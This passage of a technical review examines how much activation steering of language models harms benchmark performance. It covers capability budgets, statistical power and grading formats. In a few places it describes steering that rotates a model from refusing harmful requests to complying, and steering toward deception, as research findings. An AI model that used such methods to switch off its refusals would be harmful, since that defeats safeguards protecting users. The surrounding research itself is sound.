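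They added each vector to the residual stream at one layer. For each method and model, they chose one strength based on how well it controlled behavior on separate data, and used that strength in every test.

The next table gives the average changes for two Llama 2 Chat models, in percentage points. RACE tests reading comprehension and OpenBookQA tests elementary science. The behavior column measures the probability of the answer that shows the target behavior, and its averages are calculated from the published results for individual behaviors. The 7B results for corrigibility and hallucination are identical in every row, probably because of a copying error, so the average counts them once.

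| Model | Method | Behavior | MMLU | RACE | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | CAA | +12 | +0.1 | −0.3 | +1.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | PCA | −9 | −14.4 | −20.4 | −16.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | TopPC | −9 | −14.0 | −19.9 | −15.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | ITI | +5 | −5.3 | −9.6 | −5.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | CAA | +9 | +2.4 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | PCA | +2 | +0.4 | −4.1 | −4.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | TopPC | +4 | +0.5 | −3.8 | −4.0 |
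| Llama 2 13B | ITI | +7 | +1.4 | −3.0 | −2.6 |

CAA changed behavior the most with almost no loss of knowledge or reasoning, which doesn't fit the claim that effective steering must greatly reduce these abilities. PCA and TopPC did the most damage to the 7B model and on average pushed its behavior the wrong way, so a badly chosen vector can do harm without producing the intended behavior. On OpenBookQA, where chance is 25 percent, PCA lowered the 7B model's accuracy from about 46 percent to 30 percent, removing roughly three quarters of its above-chance score.

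Ding and colleagues would still not call CAA a success. To count as controlling a behavior, a method had to raise the probability of the target answer by at least 15 points and to at least 70 percent, among other conditions. To count as preserving ability, it could lose no more than 2 points. In the refusal tests, CAA stayed within the limit on lost ability on all four models but did not meet the standard for control on any of them. ITI met neither standard. Some of the CAA results would have passed under a less demanding standard for control.

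The ability tests were all multiple choice, which limits what CAA's near-zero losses can show about written reasoning. The MMLU scores are also odd, because the unsteered 7B model scored about 65 percent and the larger 13B model only 59. The test may partly reflect how well each model handles the question format.

Ding and colleagues suggest that some vectors reduce capability more because they overlap with the directions that favor correct answers. For refusal on the 7B model, ITI lowered the average benchmark score by 11.3 points and CAA raised it by 1.5. The overlap was 8.6 percent for ITI and 7.8 percent for CAA, a difference that seems too small to explain the gap in scores. But both figures are about five times the typical overlap between two unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions, which is further evidence against the assumption that steering vectors are unrelated to the directions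 that carry knowledge.

### Low losses at useful strengths

Even at strengths chosen to be effective, losses vary with the method. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares several methods for making Llama 3.3 70B more honest. At its chosen strength, one method, StTP, lowered the model's MMLU score by 16 points. Another, StMP, lowered it by only 3.3 points, from 82.2 to 78.9 percent. The paper attributes StTP's larger loss to excessive steering on harmless inputs, because ordinary text fell on the wrong side of its boundary for honesty. When steering for compassion, StTP largely preserved the model's abilities, and StMP lowered its MMLU score by just 0.1 points.

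Bhandari and Wade also found small losses when models wrote out their reasoning. They steered the sentiment of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured GSM8K accuracy at the strength that produced half the largest sentiment change they could achieve. Each uncompressed model lost an average of between 2 and 5 points. This is the most direct evidence against the view that any useful amount of steering ruins a model's reasoning, since steering could have caused errors at every token.

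Their procedure partly guaranteed a low figure, though. If steering at half of the maximum effect caused a loss of 10 points or more, they tried 40 percent and then 30 percent, and would have excluded a run if the loss was still too large. Most runs passed at half the maximum, but some on Llama and Mistral passed only at a lower percentage.

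## The view that the cost should be capped and the strength chosen to fit

A third view holds that the loss from steering depends on the model, the behavior, the layer and the strength, so the useful figure is the largest behavior change an operator can get while keeping the loss within a stated limit, the capability budget. On this view, the near-zero losses in the first CAA tests and the 12- and 18-point losses under Auto Steer are points on different trade-off curves, and neither result shows what a better choice of strength would have achieved. Sprejer and colleagues call for studies that vary the strength and map the whole trade-off between behavior, coherence and accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) use theory to reach a similar rule, that operators should strengthen the target concept as far as a limit on quality allows.

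Many studies choose the strength in other ways, and this affects the losses they report. Ding and colleagues chose it based on behavior alone, so a method can exceed their 2-point limit even if a slightly weaker setting would have stayed within it.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* uses the steering strength with the best combined rating for expressing the target concept, answering the instruction and writing fluently. The combined rating is a harmonic mean, which is zero if any of the three ratings is zero, so it rules out strengths that make the text incoherent. The rating doesn't include exam knowledge or mathematics, which the study measures separately, so the chosen strength could reduce either one.

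### Showing that a loss is small

A significance test with too few questions can make a harmful edit look safe, but a capability budget can require evidence that the loss is acceptably small. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes the standard method, called noninferiority testing. The analyst first sets a margin, the largest acceptable loss, and then computes a lower confidence bound for the change in performance. The edited model passes only if that bound is above the negative of the margin. Using fewer questions lowers the bound, which makes the edit less likely to pass.

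Raj built a selection procedure for CAA on this logic and tested it on Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. The behaviors were the seven from the first CAA study. The examples for each behavior went into three separate sets, one for building the vector, one for choosing the setting and one for the final test. The procedure has five steps:

1. Build a steering vector at every layer, and scale the seven vectors at each layer to a common length.
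2. Choose the layer on behavior alone. Try every layer with coefficients of 1 and −1, and find the one where the two behavior scores differ most. Then try nine coefficients, from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5, on the nine layers centered on it. Keep the layer with the largest total of its best gain upward and its best gain downward.
3. At that layer, run the steered and unsteered models on 1,500 MMLU questions, 1,418 from ARC-Challenge and 1,500 from HellaSwag. For each benchmark, compute a 95 percent lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy by resampling the questions 10,000 times.
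4. Choose the coefficient with the largest behavior gain among those whose three lower bounds all stay within the budget. A coefficient of zero, meaning no steering, is always allowed.
5. Freeze the layer and coefficient, and test them on new behavior examples and new benchmark questions. A failure does not lead to another choice.

Step 4 amounts to

maximize gain(c), subject to: lowest of the three lower bounds at c ≥ −budget

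where the gain is the change, in the intended direction, in the average probability of the answer that shows the behavior. Suppose, with invented numbers, that coefficients of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 produce gains of 0.04, 0.09, 0.15 and 0.19, and that their lowest bounds are −0.8, −2.1, −3.6 and −7 points. The rule picks 0.5 under a 1-point budget, 1 under a 3-point budget and 1.5 under a 5-point budget. It never picks 2, although 2 changes behavior most.

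### How many settings survived

Four models, seven behaviors and two directions give 56 cases for each budget. A setting passed the final test if the lower bound on its behavior gain was above zero and all three benchmarks again stayed within the budget.

| Budget | Cases that chose some steering | Settings that survived | Share of steered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 | 38% |
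| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 | 73% |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 | 77% |

With the loss capped at 1 point, the choice in 32 of the 56 cases was no steering. Of the other 24, 23 kept their behavior gain when retested but only nine passed the benchmarks again, so almost all the failures were in preserving ability. At 3 points, 48 settings kept their behavior gain and 44 passed the benchmarks. Raising the cap from 1 point to 3 added 31 settings that passed both checks, while raising it from 3 to 5 added only three.

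The models differed, though the counts are small. At 1 point, four of Mistral's five settings survived, but none of Llama 2's three did. At 3 points, Mistral had the lowest rate, with eight of 14 settings surviving, and Qwen2.5 had the highest, with 12 of 14.

The three budgets often led to the same setting, so the procedure selected only 109 distinct settings. Their average behavior gain was 0.125 on the data used for selection and 0.124 on new data. This is a shift of about 12 percentage points in the probability of the target answer, less than the 15 points that Ding and colleagues require to call a behavior controlled. The average gain was about 0.17 for Llama 2 and 0.16 for Mistral, but only 0.09 for Llama 3.1 and 0.08 for Qwen2.5. These averages include settings that later failed the benchmarks.

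In a stricter test than matching for length, Raj adjusted the strength of random vectors until they changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts about as much as the CAA vector did. These vectors moved the target behavior by an average of no more than 0.014 in any model, so the same amount of disturbance had almost no effect on that behavior without a learned direction.

The benchmark that limited the strength varied by model. It was most often MMLU for Llama 3.1 and frequently HellaSwag for Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Llama 2. A budget based only on MMLU, the usual choice in steering papers, would have allowed stronger steering in many of those cases and missed the loss on HellaSwag. HellaSwag may have been the limit partly because its score depends on the probability of every token in an ending, so steering can affect it at many points, whereas an MMLU answer depends on a single prediction.

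The procedure also doesn't find the best tradeoff between behavior and ability. It fixes the layer before running any benchmarks, then compares only four nonzero strengths in each direction. Another layer might have a smaller maximum effect on behavior but a larger effect within the allowed loss of ability.

### Sampling error and the 1-point budget

Failing a 1-point limit is weak evidence of damage, because 1,500 questions are barely enough to enforce so small a limit. Suppose steering flips 6 percent of the answers and corrects as many as it spoils. The paired standard error is √(0.06 ÷ 1,500), or 0.63 points, so the lower bound of the confidence interval is 1.0 points below the measured change if the interval is one-sided, or 1.2 points if it is two-sided. A setting with no measured loss would then just fail the limit.

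Such a setting also has to pass three benchmarks at once. If the three results are independent, an edit that does no harm but flips 6 percent of answers would pass the final benchmarks only 4 to 9 percent of the time. If it flipped 2 percent, it would pass 41 to 58 percent of the time. Raj observed a pass rate of nine in 24, which harmless edits would produce if they flipped between 2 and 3 percent of answers. This is plausible, since Dutta and colleagues often found more flips in compressed models.

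Selection makes the final test harder still, because the rule favors settings that did well on the first set of questions, some of them by luck, and that luck doesn't carry over to new ones.

Chance could therefore explain most of the failures at 1 point, and perhaps all of them. But real losses of half a point would look much the same, and Raj doesn't report the flip shares that would help to separate the two. By Miller's sample-size formula, a benchmark would need about 4,700 questions, roughly three times as many as the study used, to give a harmless edit with 6 percent flips an 80 percent chance of passing a 1-point limit.

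With a cap of 3 points, chance explains fewer of the failures, unless stronger steering flips many more answers. If 6 percent of answers flip, at most about one of 55 harmless edits would fail the final benchmarks by chance, but 11 of the 55 settings failed. If 10 percent flip, between five and ten harmless edits would fail, which is not far from 11. At 6 percent, a measured loss of 1.8 to 2 points on one benchmark is enough to fail a setting, so a failure doesn't mean that the model lost 3 points.

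### Losses outside the protected benchmarks

A budget limits only the losses that its benchmarks measure. Raj tested the settings chosen under the 3-point budget on 64 GSM8K problems, and accuracy fell by an average of 10.24 points, more than three times the budget.

Only 14 of the 56 cases individually showed a clear drop, but 64 problems are too few for the other 42 to count as evidence of safety. If a fifth of the answers flipped, a drop would have to reach about 11 points to be distinguishable from chance.

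The 56 cases include the 15 settings that failed the final test, so the average may overstate the loss among the settings that passed. The failed settings probably don't account for the entire loss, because they would have had to lose an average of 38 points each.

The settings also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. On WikiText-2, a collection of encyclopedia text, perplexity rose by an average of 6.63 percent, meaning the models gave the actual next token a probability about 6 percent lower than before. This result is based on 32,768 predictions per model, so it is much less noisy than the GSM8K result, but it is harder to tell how much the loss matters in practice.

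Raj gave each model 24 prompts for each of three behaviors (sycophancy, refusal and hallucination) and collected replies with the vector subtracted, with no steering and with the vector added. In 12 of the 288 prompt sets (4 percent), at least one reply was still running after 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from two Llama 3.1 settings. When the refusal vector was subtracted, this happened on seven of 24 prompts, and when the hallucination vector was added, it happened on five of 24. The first of these settings had met the 3-point budget when it was chosen, yet an operator who deployed it would have seen 29 percent of such replies go unfinished.

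The behavior gains also carried over unevenly. A language model scored each behavior in the remaining replies from 0 to 4, and nobody checked its scores against human ratings. Sycophancy changed as intended, from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 with the vector subtracted and 2.77 with it added. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether the vector was added or subtracted, so subtracting it did not make the models more truthful in writing.

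Raj replies that these results don't invalidate the method but "define its scope". Staying within the budget provides statistical evidence about performance on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, and no assurance about anything else. Raj is right, but this is a large concession, because anyone who steers a chatbot wants it to keep working through problems and finishing its answers, and the three multiple-choice tests predicted both poorly. The audits are evidence against this choice of benchmarks more than against the idea of a budget, since an operator who cares about written mathematics can add GSM8K to the protected set.

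Adding GSM8K would take a lot of computation. Even if harmless steering flipped only 10 percent of answers, it would need to be tested on about 870 problems, by Miller's formula, to have an 80 percent chance of passing a 3-point limit. Testing eight nonzero coefficients for each of the 28 combinations of model and behavior would then require generating nearly 200,000 written solutions. That is feasible for models of this size, but the computation grows with model size and with every ability added to the list.

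### Limits on unfinished answers and on drift

Unfinished answers are easier to count than wrong ones because counting them requires no grading. When Bhandari and Wade steered the length of a model's reasoning, they came to exclude any steering strength at which more than 10 percent of replies failed to end or fell into repetition. The same limit would have ruled out both Llama 3.1 settings that produced endless replies.

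The limit replaced an earlier rule that aimed for a share of the largest behavior change. With reasoning length, the largest change was often the collapse to empty replies, so the rule selected strengths at which the model was breaking down. The average GSM8K loss was 53 points where at least 30 percent of replies failed near the chosen strength, compared with 8 points where fewer than 5 percent failed. Under a rule that starts from the behavior, a broken model can therefore count as a strongly steered one unless something else limits the damage.

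Another option is to limit how far steering changes the model's predictions. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) compares the next-token probabilities with and without steering as the model writes, and uses the largest strength that keeps the divergence under a threshold. The strength therefore adapts to each context, and no benchmark is needed. But the divergence includes every change in the output, even the intended one, so a strict threshold also limits the behavior that steering is meant to produce.

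Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CANS*, avoid this problem by measuring the two effects on different text. They estimate the benefit from examples of the target behavior and the drift from general-purpose prompts. Their method also spreads the budget across the network. Instead of adding one vector, it multiplies the activation of each neuron in the model's feed-forward layers by its own coefficient:

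coefficient = 1 + k · g ÷ (F + λ)

Here g is the estimated effect on the target behavior of scaling the neuron up, F measures how much that scaling disturbs predictions on general text, and λ is a small constant that prevents extreme values. The budget sets k, which is the same for every neuron. The coefficient changes a lot for a neuron that helps the behavior and has little effect on general text, but stays close to 1 for a neuron that general text depends on. The coefficients are fixed, so Wu and colleagues build them into the weights, which has the same effect as scaling the activations during each run.

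The reported losses are small. On Qwen3-4B, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on HarmBench, a safety test, fell from 15.50 to 1.75 percent, while the average score on three ability benchmarks fell by 1.11 points. On Llama 3.1 8B, the hallucination rate on TruthfulQA fell from 17.75 to 0.75 percent, while the average ability score fell by 0.06 points. The examples used to build that edit also came from TruthfulQA, so part of that drop in hallucination may come from the edit fitting the benchmark's style of question.

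These results suggest that an operator can get much more behavior change for a given loss by choosing where in the network to intervene as well as how strongly. They don't guarantee a minimum accuracy, however. The formula relies on an approximation that holds for small changes, so the real drift can exceed the budget, and Wu and colleagues describe low drift as a stand-in for preserved ability, with no guarantee on any particular task. An average fall of 1.11 points across three benchmarks could also hide a fall of 3.3 points on one and none on the other two.

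## Whether the usual benchmarks can detect the damage

Raj chose settings that lost no more than 3 points on multiple-choice tests, but they lost an average of about 10 points on written arithmetic. Much of the disagreement over how much damage steering does may come from this difference in scoring format. Most of the near-zero losses were measured by scoring answer probabilities, and many of the large ones by scoring generated answers, though there are exceptions both ways. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) point out in *Beyond Multiple Choice* that researchers have mostly studied steering vectors on multiple-choice and toy tasks. The format that tends to show smaller losses may therefore have shaped the field's impression of the damage.

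### Why a model can pass one test and fail the other

Answer-probability scoring checks only whether the model gives the correct letter a higher probability than each wrong letter. In an invented example, an unsteered model gives the correct letter a probability of 90 percent. Steering the model toward humor moves 97 percent of the probability to the opening words of a joke, leaving 1.5 percent for the correct letter and 0.5 percent for each of the three wrong letters. This method still marks the question correct, although the model would almost never answer it if left to write freely.

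A written answer can go wrong at every token. If steering adds a probability p of a fatal error at each token, and the errors are independent, then

chance that an answer of T tokens escapes = (1 − p)^T

With p at 0.1 percent, a one-letter answer avoids error 99.9 percent of the time, a 200-token solution 82 percent of the time and a 2,000-token solution only 14 percent of the time. Real models sometimes correct their own mistakes, so accuracy probably declines more slowly than this. But the formula shows how an edit can be harmless on MMLU and still ruin a long calculation, even if it affects both kinds of ability equally. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites a similar finding by Brumley and colleagues that text became less fluent when they applied in-context vectors, a related method, over multiple inference steps.

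Harabor, Ye and colleagues reached the same conclusion in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026) after steering 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers.

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, by contrast, MMLU was more sensitive to steering than two tests of written replies. A language model graded the replies in both tests, and such a grader may not mark down a fluent answer for a factual error. To expose lost knowledge, a writing task therefore needs an answer that a grader can check.

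Perplexity doesn't depend on answer format, but it can miss other kinds of damage. Researchers often have the unsteered model compute the perplexity of text that the steered model wrote. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) points out that a repetitive loop often has low perplexity, because each repetition is easy to predict, while an original idea may have high perplexity. A model stuck in a loop can therefore score better than one that works normally. Perplexity on a fixed text, such as the encyclopedia articles that Raj used, avoids this problem, but it measures only how well the model predicts the next token of someone else's writing, so it can't show whether the model would finish an answer of its own.

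### Correct answers that count as wrong

A steered model can also lose points without losing knowledge. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe a clear example in *Circuits Updates*, though they present it as preliminary and were not testing steering. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-option questions. When they added a statement to each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent, about what guessing would give.

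Goel and colleagues traced the drop between the two scores to a single feature connected with refusal, which reduced the model's attention to the correct option. Suppressing that feature brought accuracy back to 93 percent, so the model had kept most of its knowledge about these questions. Anyone who saw only the two scores would conclude that it had lost all of it.

Steering a model to refuse more may produce the same effect, which could account for part of the MMLU loss when Panickssery and colleagues added the refusal vector. A multiple-choice score can't show whether a model is unable or unwilling to pick the correct answer. Correcting for chance doesn't help, because a model that withholds half its answers and a model that guesses get the same score.

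When benchmarks use written answers, the usual problem is the answers' format. For example, missing answer tags may explain part of the losses Sprejer and colleagues reported.

### Scores around a full circle of angles

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, tested both formats over an unusually wide range of settings. Their method rotates the activations instead of adding a vector to them. It picks out a two-dimensional plane that contains the refusal direction, finds the part p of the activations x that lies in that plane, and turns it to a chosen angle θ:

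x′ = x − p + |p| · u(θ)

Here |p| is the length of p, and u(θ) is the unit vector at the chosen angle. The rotation does not change the length of the activations, so there is no coefficient to set too high. As the angle goes around the circle, a model changes from refusing harmful requests to complying with them and back.

Vu and Nguyen steered six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and tested them every 10 degrees around the steering circle with tinyBenchmarks, a set of benchmarks reduced to 100 questions each. They are ARC, MMLU, GSM8K, TruthfulQA, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. In most models, scores stayed close to the unsteered level at most angles, and in many cases they were higher.

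The exception was Qwen2.5 3B, whose scores fell on all the benchmarks at angles between 160 and 280 degrees. Vu and Nguyen suggest that the plane also contained an unrelated feature, and that smaller models are more prone to such interference. A single test at 90 degrees would have missed this drop, which spans a third of the circle.

Part of that fall came from grading. Vu and Nguyen scored GSM8K with two rules. The strict rule requires the expected format, while the flexible one takes the last number in the reply as the answer. The model often reached the correct number but wrote it in the wrong format, so its strict score was much lower than its flexible score. The flexible rule can also be wrong, for example when a reply mentions another number after the answer. The format problem doesn't explain the losses on the other benchmarks in the same region.

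The stable scores are weaker evidence than they seem, for two reasons. One is the small sample size. If steering flips 10 percent of the answers on a 100-question test and does no net harm, the measured change has a standard error of about 3 points. Some scores will therefore land 5 or 6 points above or below the unsteered model's score by chance, and a real loss of 4 points at one angle would be easy to miss.

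The other reason is that Vu and Nguyen ran these benchmarks with an adaptive version of the method, which rotates activations only if they already point toward refusal. In their measurements, activations from harmful requests pointed toward refusal on average, and those from harmless requests pointed the other way. Exam questions are harmless, so the method probably left many of their activations unchanged. This helps an operator who wants to control refusal without affecting ordinary questions, but it makes the benchmarks much less useful for measuring the damage from rotating every prompt's activations.

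Without the adaptive rule, the two 3B models often produced incoherent text over a wide range of angles. Llama 3.2 3B inserted refusal phrases in various languages into its replies to English prompts, and Qwen2.5 3B did so mainly in Chinese. The models with 7 billion or more parameters stayed coherent at every angle.

### Losses hidden in an average

An overall MMLU score can conceal a large loss in some subjects. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, 2026) describes an edit that was almost intended to cause such a loss. The aim was to make models judge an argument by its logical form and ignore whether its conclusion is plausible. Models tend to accept the argument "flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers", although the conclusion doesn't follow.

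Maraia and colleagues wrote a second version of each argument with letters in place of the content words. They then trained small networks to predict, from the model's activations on the original, what its activations on the lettered version would be. During a run, they blended this prediction x̂ into the residual stream at several middle layers:

x′ = (1 − α) · x + α · x̂

The strength α rises during the argument to a maximum between 0 and 1. The main measure of the edit's effect on its target multiplies accuracy by one minus the gap between arguments where logic and plausibility agree and arguments where they conflict. The edit raised this score from 58.1 to 97.0 percent in English, averaged over six models.

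Maraia and colleagues also tested the steered models on a multilingual version of MMLU. As steering strength increased, accuracy fell sharply in factual subjects such as geography, biology and world history, but often fell less in formal logic. They had expected this pattern because the edit suppresses the content of the words, and they suggest using the edit only for tasks that need it.

Both groups of subjects got worse overall, so the losses were unequal rather than offset by gains. An average hides either pattern. Suppose steering lowers accuracy by 12 points in 14 of MMLU's 57 subjects and leaves the rest unchanged. With equal weight for each subject, the overall score falls by 2.9 points, which is within a 3-point limit. If steering also raises accuracy by 10 points in ten other subjects, the overall score falls by only 1.2 points. A hospital that uses the model for biology questions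 would still face the 12-point loss.

Perplexity would have revealed little of this damage. At the strengths Maraia and colleagues selected, it rose by at most about 5 percent on ordinary web text. They take this as a sign that the method is safe for general text generation, but a model can write fluently and still get geography wrong.

### Coding and long answers

Few results on coding benchmarks seem to exist, and none of them come from steering a behavior such as sycophancy or refusal. *Failure by Interference* (2025) reports HumanEval scores for models steered to close their parentheses correctly. The method multiplies the outputs of 20 attention heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Attention heads are the components that move information between token positions.

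| Model | HumanEval, unsteered | HumanEval, steered | Change in tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 30.48% | 29.87% | −1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 11.58% | 17.07% | +9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 10.36% | 10.97% | +1 |

The last column converts the percentages into tasks, out of 164. A change of one task in either direction is not evidence of a real effect. Even Llama 2's gain of nine tasks might be partly luck, since the figure comes from the number of heads that performed best. When the edit covered up to 60 heads, CodeLlama and Pythia lost 1 to 1.5 percent, or about two tasks. All three models are also weak at programming by current standards, and when a model solves only 17 of 164 tasks, its score has little room to fall.

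*Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026) is closer to ordinary steering. It adds an average activation difference at one layer to make three code models more likely to use a particular programming language or library. The edits often worked, sometimes even when the prompt instructed otherwise, but stronger edits could lower output quality. A language model judged whether each reply used the intended language or library. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't fully measure whether the code is correct, so a program in the right language could count as a success even if it crashes.

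No scores exist yet for behavioral steering on MBPP, a larger set of short Python tasks, or on LiveCodeBench, which uses newer and harder competition problems. Code is a demanding test because one wrong character can make a program fail, and it is easy to grade because a computer can run it. Without these scores, there is no good basis for saying that steering a model's persona or honesty leaves its programming ability intact.

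For written reasoning, the most informative results come from GSM8K, where solutions are short. Bhandari and Wade found average losses of 2 to 5 points on it when they steered sentiment. Current reasoning models may write tens of thousands of tokens before they answer, so they have far more chances to make errors but also more chances to correct them. The GSM8K losses don't show which effect is larger.

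Benchmarks made up of single questions may miss differences between steering methods that develop over a long conversation. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports 40 ten-turn conversations in which Llama 3.3 70B, steered toward compassion, talked with a simulated user in distress. With one method, SwFC, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4 percent to about 18 percent by turn 9. With another, StMP, the share stayed stable.

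### The smallest drop each test could detect

With the paired standard error from Kübler and colleagues, the smallest drop that a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting, at the usual 5 percent threshold, is about

2.8 × √( share of answers that flip ÷ number of questions )

The factor is 1.96 for the threshold plus 0.84 for the 80 percent chance. The table applies the formula to tests of known size and gives drops in percentage points.

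| Study | Test | Questions | Smallest drop if 10% flip | Smallest drop if 20% flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM Self-Recognition* | Full MMLU | 14,042 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Raj | MMLU, HellaSwag (each) | 1,500 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Raj | ARC-Challenge | 1,418 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Panickssery and colleagues | Two-option MMLU | 570 | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| Sprejer and colleagues | MMLU, written | 171 | 6.8 | 9.6 |
| *Failure by Interference* | HumanEval | 164 | 6.9 | 9.8 |
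| Vu and Nguyen | Each tinyBenchmark | 100 | 8.9 | 12.5 |
| Raj | GSM8K, per setting | 64 | none | 15.7 |

The entry "none" means that 64 problems can't reliably reveal any drop when 10 percent of answers flip, because the score can then fall by at most 10 percentage points, which is too small a drop to detect with so few problems. Two other rows are approximate. Panickssery and colleagues averaged probabilities instead of counting correct answers, which may have made their test somewhat more sensitive. The tinyBenchmarks questions were chosen to represent the full benchmarks, so a formula for random samples is only a rough guide.

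The tests closest to ordinary use are among the smallest. The three that consist entirely of written answers have 64, 164 and 171 questions, while the multiple-choice tests outside tinyBenchmarks have between 570 and 14,042. Researchers have therefore measured the harm to written answers less precisely. The losses Sprejer and colleagues found are large enough to detect anyway, but finding no significant loss on one of these small tests is weak evidence that there was none.

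At the other extreme, *LLM Self-Recognition* uses 14,042 MMLU questions. It steers models with random vectors so that their text carries a recognizable signature, and it reports small but consistent drops in the Llama models' scores, of no more than 2 percent in any setting. On a test this large, a drop near 2 percent is very unlikely to be chance, though it would have been indistinguishable from zero on 100 questions. Because the vectors were random, however, these results are only weak evidence of how much a sycophancy or honesty vector would lower scores.

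### What a convincing test would contain

A convincing test would use the settings intended for deployment, including the steering strength and the token positions where the vector is applied. A result at half that strength is a poor substitute, because a stronger push in the same direction can change the effect rather than just increase it. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that makes a model perform four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt designed the vector to do this, and an averaged vector like CAA's may behave more regularly. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer for one task and together steer for a third, unrelated one, so an operator who combines edits would need to test the combination.

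The test would include many of the same questions in both multiple-choice and written-answer form. If a steered model still ranks the options correctly but writes wrong answers, it has kept the knowledge but lost some of the ability to use it. If its score drops with strict grading but not with flexible grading, the loss is mostly in how it formats answers. The report should count wrong, unreadable and unfinished written answers separately, since a user may be able to work around an odd format but not a wrong number.

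The tasks should include executable code and problems that take thousands of tokens to solve, with the same token limit as in deployment. Each test needs about 2,000 questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point drop when 10 percent of answers flip. Most single subjects in MMLU are too small for that, so it makes sense to choose a few larger groups in advance, such as factual recall and formal reasoning, and report each separately.

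Finally, the researchers should include a setting they expect to damage the model, such as the same vector at several times the intended strength. If the score doesn't fall, either the test can't detect damage or the steering wasn't applied. This check would probably have revealed a problem with the identical TriviaQA scores that Li and colleagues published for their Qwen models.

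## How the loss grows with steering strength and varies with model size

As steering strength increases, a model's benchmark scores usually change little at first and then fall steeply. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) shows this pattern on a strength scale from 0 to 300. Scores on two benchmarks stay mostly stable below about 50, drop sharply between 50 and 150, and approach zero at higher strengths. Perplexity begins to climb at about 40 under every method compared.

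Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described a similar pattern in 2024, when they raised and lowered 29 features related to social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model now long out of date. Steering between −5 and 5 on their scale, a range they called the sweet spot, had little effect on the model's general abilities. Outside that range, ability declined, sometimes until the model was unusable.

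The numbers on these scales don't apply to other models. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) reports that Mistral 7B wrote usable text at every tested coefficient from −2.5 to 2.5, but produced none at −6. Llama 3.1 8B also broke down at extreme positive coefficients, while Qwen 2.5 and Phi-3.5 Mini stayed usable over a wider range.

The quality of the steering vector also affects the strength at which performance starts to fall. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) finds that as strength rises, CAA vectors, which are averaged over many examples, damage a model's text more slowly than vectors made from very few examples. On MMLU, the vectors that did the least damage were made from 89 examples for an 8B Llama model and 55 for a 70B one.

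### Too much steering weakens the behavior too

Stronger steering can weaken the intended behavior. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, including personality traits, deception, talking like a pirate and impersonating Marie Curie. They tried coefficients from 1 to 20 at layer 15 and had GPT-4.1 rate the replies from 0 to 100. Ratings for the intended behavior rose to a peak at a low or moderate coefficient, then declined. Coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout and came close to zero at the largest coefficients.

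Past the peak, adding strength makes the model worse and weakens the behavior. The peak varied by behavior. Simple style cues and personas such as the pirate reached the highest ratings, while personality traits and misbehavior such as deception peaked at lower ratings and began to decline at lower strengths. When Bas and Novak built the vector for a vegan persona from more examples, they could steer harder before the quality of the text collapsed.

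Coherence averaged 49.3 over all trials, compared with about 88 with prompting instead of steering. That average may include many strengths past the peak, so it probably overstates the damage at a well-chosen strength. The ratings also measure text quality, not factual accuracy.

### A theory of steering strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive similar curves mathematically for a model much simpler than a real one, with no layers or attention. It gives each context (the text so far) its own vector, and a single matrix turns that vector into a score for every next token. Each token belongs to exactly one concept, each context contains tokens from only one concept, and the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. The steering vector is the average difference between contexts that belong to the target concept and contexts that don't, much as in CAA.

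In this setting, steering multiplies the probability p(z) of each token z by an exponential factor and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

steered probability of z = p(z) · exp(α · M(z)) ÷ Σ p(z′) · exp(α · M(z′))

Here α is the steering strength and the sum runs over all tokens z′. M(z) measures how much more likely z is in the target contexts than in the others, on a logarithmic scale. It is positive for tokens of the target concept and negative for the rest.

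Suppose an operator steers toward joy and the next word has only three candidates, with invented values of M: −1 for "table", 1 for "pleasant" and 2 for "ecstatic". The formula gives these probabilities:

| Strength | "table" | "pleasant" | "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% |
| 3 | 1% | 31% | 69% |
| 5 | 0% | 6% | 94% |

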